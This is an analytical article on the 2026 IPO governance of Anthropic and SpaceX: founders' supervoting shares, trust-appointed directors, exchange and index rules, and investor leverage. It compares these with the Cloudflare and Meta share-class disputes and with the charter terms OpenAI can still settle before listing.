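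In early October, directors chosen by the trust held three of the six occupied board seats. Amodei could normally break a tie, but not when he had a conflict of interest, as he plainly did here. So at least one of the trust's directors must have supported the founders' share or not voted against it, even if the trust had filled its empty seat by then. Investors with preferred stock gave up their right to elect a director, so they presumably consented too, either to the new charter or in advance through the terms of their shares. Anthropic's filings with Delaware's Division of Corporations should give the dates.

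Anthropic issued the share immediately before the offering instead of at its closing. Legal 500's lawyer thinks it did this to secure the controlled-company exemptions from the start of trading. But according to KSL, Anthropic already qualified for them through the trust's power over the board.

Another Nasdaq rule made the listing itself a firmer deadline for the founders. A company may list on Nasdaq with unequal voting rights, but once listed it may not reduce its public shareholders' voting rights, for example by issuing new supervoting stock. The New York Stock Exchange has the same policy. If Anthropic had listed under its June draft, its founders could hardly have created the Class F share later.

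### What each group could demand

| Who | What they can demand | When that power ends | What they did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing investors | Changes to the charter, in return for their votes | When their preferred shares become ordinary stock at the IPO | Made no known public objection to Anthropic's founders' share |
| Employees | Anything that enough of them would resign over | Never, though it weakens if the company can replace them | Made no known joint demand, but Anthropic's staff got Class E votes |
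| Underwriters | Terms that make the shares easier to sell | When they sign the underwriting agreement at pricing | Sold both offerings with founder control intact |
| Anchor investors, who promise large orders early | Better terms in return for the order | When the company sells them the shares | Put $26.0 billion into non-voting Anthropic stock |
| Public pension funds | Whatever other buyers can, plus publicity | When an index they track adds the stock, if they cannot leave it out | Objected to SpaceX's terms and asked Anthropic to wait |
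| SEC staff | Fuller or clearer disclosure | When the registration statement takes effect, for changes before the sale | Commented on drafts |
| Nasdaq | Compliance with its rules | Never, while the company is listed | Listed both companies |
| Index providers | A minimum of votes in public hands | Never, but removing a huge company is disruptive | FTSE Russell scheduled Anthropic's entry for December |
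| State attorneys general | Whatever charity and consumer law supports | Never | Eight states sued OpenAI |

Existing investors had the best chance to refuse the founders' share, because Anthropic needed their votes and they could read the drafts before the public could. But they also had the most to lose from a failed IPO. The seven technology companies in the private placement do business with Anthropic, so they can protect themselves by bargaining for commercial terms instead of votes. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, one of Anthropic's directors, expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the IPO itself. No account suggests that the fund asked for anything in return.

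Employees could stop an IPO if enough of them threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did over Altman's dismissal in 2023. But a listing is how they turn their stock into cash, so they are unlikely to delay it over the founders' voting rights.

Public pension funds raised concerns but had little leverage. On 15 October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who manages the city's pension funds, asked Amodei to delay the IPO until Anthropic had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. The funds had about $7 million in Anthropic through private equity holdings, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. That is roughly 0.002% of their $330 billion. Anthropic filed publicly eleven days after Levine's request.

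Levine could not credibly threaten to keep the city's funds from investing in Anthropic, either. The city tracks the Russell 3000 index, so its funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index, his spokesperson said in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*.

Index providers could do more, because excluding a company would remove a large group of guaranteed buyers. After Snap sold non-voting shares to the public in 2017, S&P Dow Jones stopped adding companies with several share classes to the S&P 500 and its related indexes, but it dropped the ban in 2023. FTSE Russell chose a milder rule that requires the public to hold more than 5% of a company's votes. The shares in Anthropic's IPO carry about 7.5% of the general vote, so the rule had no effect there. The shares in SpaceX's IPO carry only about 1%, though other outside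 shareholders may count towards the 5% as their lock-ups end. How FTSE Russell treated SpaceX needs checking.

SEC staff could not object to the founders' share because they review disclosure, not merit. They also may not have prompted it, since some edits between drafts reflect only business developments or the company's own choices, according to National Law Review.

### Do founders pay for control through a lower price?

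A lawyer writing for Legal 500 advises founders to write their control into the charter before selling the first public share and to disclose it prominently. "The price will reflect it, and that is the bargain," he writes. Jensen and Meckling's theory likewise holds that founders pay for their own control.

Bebchuk and Kastiel's reply, that other early shareholders share the cost, is even stronger at Anthropic, whose founders own a much smaller part of the company than Musk does of SpaceX. Suppose the founders' control makes every share worth 5% less and the market prices this in fully, so that the shares sell for $83 instead of $87.37. Buyers in the IPO lose nothing, because they paid the lower price. The founders lose about $7 billion on their 1.7 billion shares, while employees, early investors and other existing holders lose about $45 billion. So even if the market prices founder control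 correctly, the founders bear only about one-seventh of the cost, and much less after they have given most of their stock away.

The people who would have borne the rest had votes and months of notice, yet none is known to have objected. Perhaps they thought founder control would raise the company's value, or at least not reduce it much. They may also have cared more about being able to sell, or not wanted to quarrel with founders their investment depended on.

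The demand for the two offerings doesn't show whether buyers applied a discount. Anthropic had far more orders than shares, but investors who would have paid $87 for a company with equal votes will still compete for its shares at $83. The valuation doesn't show it either. CNA reported in mid-October, when the founders' 50.1% was already public, that Anthropic was aiming for $2 trillion, but it listed at $1.5 trillion on the broadest count. Founder control might explain some of the difference, but so might the slump in AI shares.

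Index funds weaken the theory because they buy regardless of price. They generally buy after the IPO, but the active managers who set the offer price can expect to sell to them.

Active managers are not free to ignore a huge company either, as Ann Lipton argued about SpaceX. If a stock makes up 2% of the index and rises by half, a manager who left it out falls a percentage point behind. A manager who dislikes the governance might be right about the company's prospects over ten years and still lose clients in the first year. The same manager would be a point ahead if the stock fell by half, so managers who buy it are avoiding a gamble more than an expected loss. They can also buy less than the index weight, which puts some downward pressure on the price.

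Some buyers hardly considered price, although the theory depends on investors who focus on it. Shang Chou, co-founder of the investment firm Dishmi Capital, told Reuters that with founders like Musk and Altman "you focus less on valuation" and more on having been offered a seat, The Standard reported.

### What can change after the listing

Founders who control the shareholder vote can block almost any later reduction in their power. Musk has 82% of the votes at SpaceX. Anthropic's seven co-founders have about 61%, including 1.6% each from their own shares, according to Financial Express. But the Anthropic co-founders cannot change the charter without the board, where the trust's directors can stop them.

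Increasing founders' power after a listing is harder, as Cloudflare found. The internet security company listed in 2019 with ten-vote shares for its founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn. Their share of the vote fell from 60% in 2021 to 50.3% by June 2026, and at that rate they would have lost their majority by December. National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare* describes a plan to prevent this, which a committee of three directors approved. The founders would exchange each ten-vote share for an ordinary share and a preferred share with nine votes and almost no economic value. Every holder of an ordinary share would also get a new non-voting one. The founders could then sell most of their stock by value and keep nearly all their votes.

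Both big proxy advisers opposed the plan, and holders of less than 18% of the votes outside the founders' camp supported it, but the founders' majority was enough to pass it. Shareholders sued, and on 16 October Vice Chancellor Travis Laster blocked the plan until the case is decided, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026).

Laster rejected most of the shareholders' legal arguments but found it reasonably probable that the committee had not acted in good faith. The committee had met eighteen times and kept hundreds of pages of records. But its members used disappearing Signal messages after being warned that litigation was likely, and one asked a chatbot only about the benefits of founder control. They hired Professor Sonnenfeld, who has also written about SpaceX's supervoting shares, knowing that he favoured such structures.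 When one proposal fell short of what Prince wanted, he sent angry texts and threatened to resign. Laster also found that nobody could unwind the plan once it had gone through.

The ruling is not final. On 3 November the court sent Delaware's Supreme Court an appeal on how to judge directors' good faith, according to Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026). No decision had been reported by the end of November.

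Meta announced a similar plan five days after Laster's ruling. It would give every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they own, so Mark Zuckerberg could sell up to half his stake and keep his 61% of the votes. Investors filed ten suits, and the lead plaintiffs include California's teachers' pension fund and the Danish pension group PFA. Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* reports that Zuckerberg could sell a fifth of his new shares at once, for nearly $24 billion by an estimate in the suits.

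On 18 November Meta promised the court not to issue the shares before or during a trial that starts on 19 April 2027. The promise also delays a planned $60 billion share sale to help pay for AI, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. Meta abandoned a similar plan in 2017 shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta may have a better case this time because it can cite internal forecasts that it could need hundreds of billions of dollars for AI. Zuckerberg is also in no immediate danger of losing his majority.

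Anthropic's founders already have what Cloudflare's founders wanted, and they got it before public investors bought shares. Musk could still use Meta's method at SpaceX, as Bebchuk and Kastiel warned. Texas's 3% ownership threshold would make it much harder for shareholders to sue.

Legislatures can change the terms for investors who have already bought. Until March 2025, a Delaware deal that benefited a controlling shareholder could avoid a court's full fairness review only if both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Delaware then made either approval enough, except when the controller is buying out everyone else. Cloudflare's plan had too little outside support to qualify under the old rule. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the new law in February 2026. Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review* welcomes it, but the firm advised Cloudflare's committee.

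Sunset clauses may not take effect on schedule, because the company can amend them. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit over The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company that had extended its founder's extra votes beyond their original sunset. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Blesses MFW Process* (2022) attributes the dismissal to the extension's approval by both independent directors and outside shareholders. A founder may also be able to delay a sunset without an amendment. A suit filed in April 2026 accuses GitLab's chairman of pushing the software company into a $400 million share buyback that would lift him back above half the votes and delay his sunset, according to Bloomberg Law's *GitLab Founder, Board Hit With Investor Suit Over Stock Buybacks* (2026). A court has yet to rule on the claim.

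Anthropic's sunset would also be slow. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus includes the 450-day transition, so the Class F share would last that long after too few founders remained.

### What OpenAI can still settle

OpenAI's listing terms are not yet public, so its founders, investors and regulators can still influence them. Some must be settled before the shares trade, but others can change at any time.

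| Provision | Last point at which it can change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Extra votes for Altman or other insiders | The listing, because exchange rules restrict new supervoting stock afterwards | The board and shareholders, plus the Foundation if the shares vote on directors |
| A sunset on any extra votes | The listing, unless the people who hold the votes agree later | The same |
| The Foundation's right to appoint directors | None. The Foundation can give it up after 21 days' notice to California | The Foundation |
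| Shareholders' power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote | None, but a change after the listing needs a public vote | The board and a majority of the votes |
| The safety committee's power to halt a release | None while it rests on a private contract. Moving it into the charter is easiest before the listing | The Foundation and the company |
| A larger vote to give up public benefit status | None, but adding it after the listing needs a public vote | The board and a majority of the votes |
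| Limits on shareholders' lawsuits | None. The board can usually change the bylaws, within Delaware's limits | The board, or shareholders too if the company moves to Texas |

The extra votes matter most because they are the hardest term to add or remove later. Without them, no single holder could rewrite OpenAI's charter after an IPO. The Foundation and Microsoft together own about 45% of the company, which would fall to about 42% if OpenAI sold new shares amounting to 8% of the company. If every share has one vote, they would still need roughly one in seven of the remaining votes to pass an amendment. That protects the safety terms in place when OpenAI lists, but it also makes it harder to add any that are missing.

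Outsiders who want OpenAI's charter to include the safety committee's powers, or a limit on insiders' votes, need to ask before the charter is published. Anthropic priced its shares only 23 days after its first public filing, so those who wait will have very little time.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can ask for changes now because their agreements with OpenAI remain in force. Daily Sabah reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it concealed risks and failed to adopt adequate safeguards. OpenAI would have to describe a serious unresolved suit in its prospectus, which gives it a reason to settle before the offering, and the states could ask for safety commitments in a settlement. Existing investors and the Foundation's directors can also ask for changes, but the investors and the Foundation both stand to gain from a high offer price.
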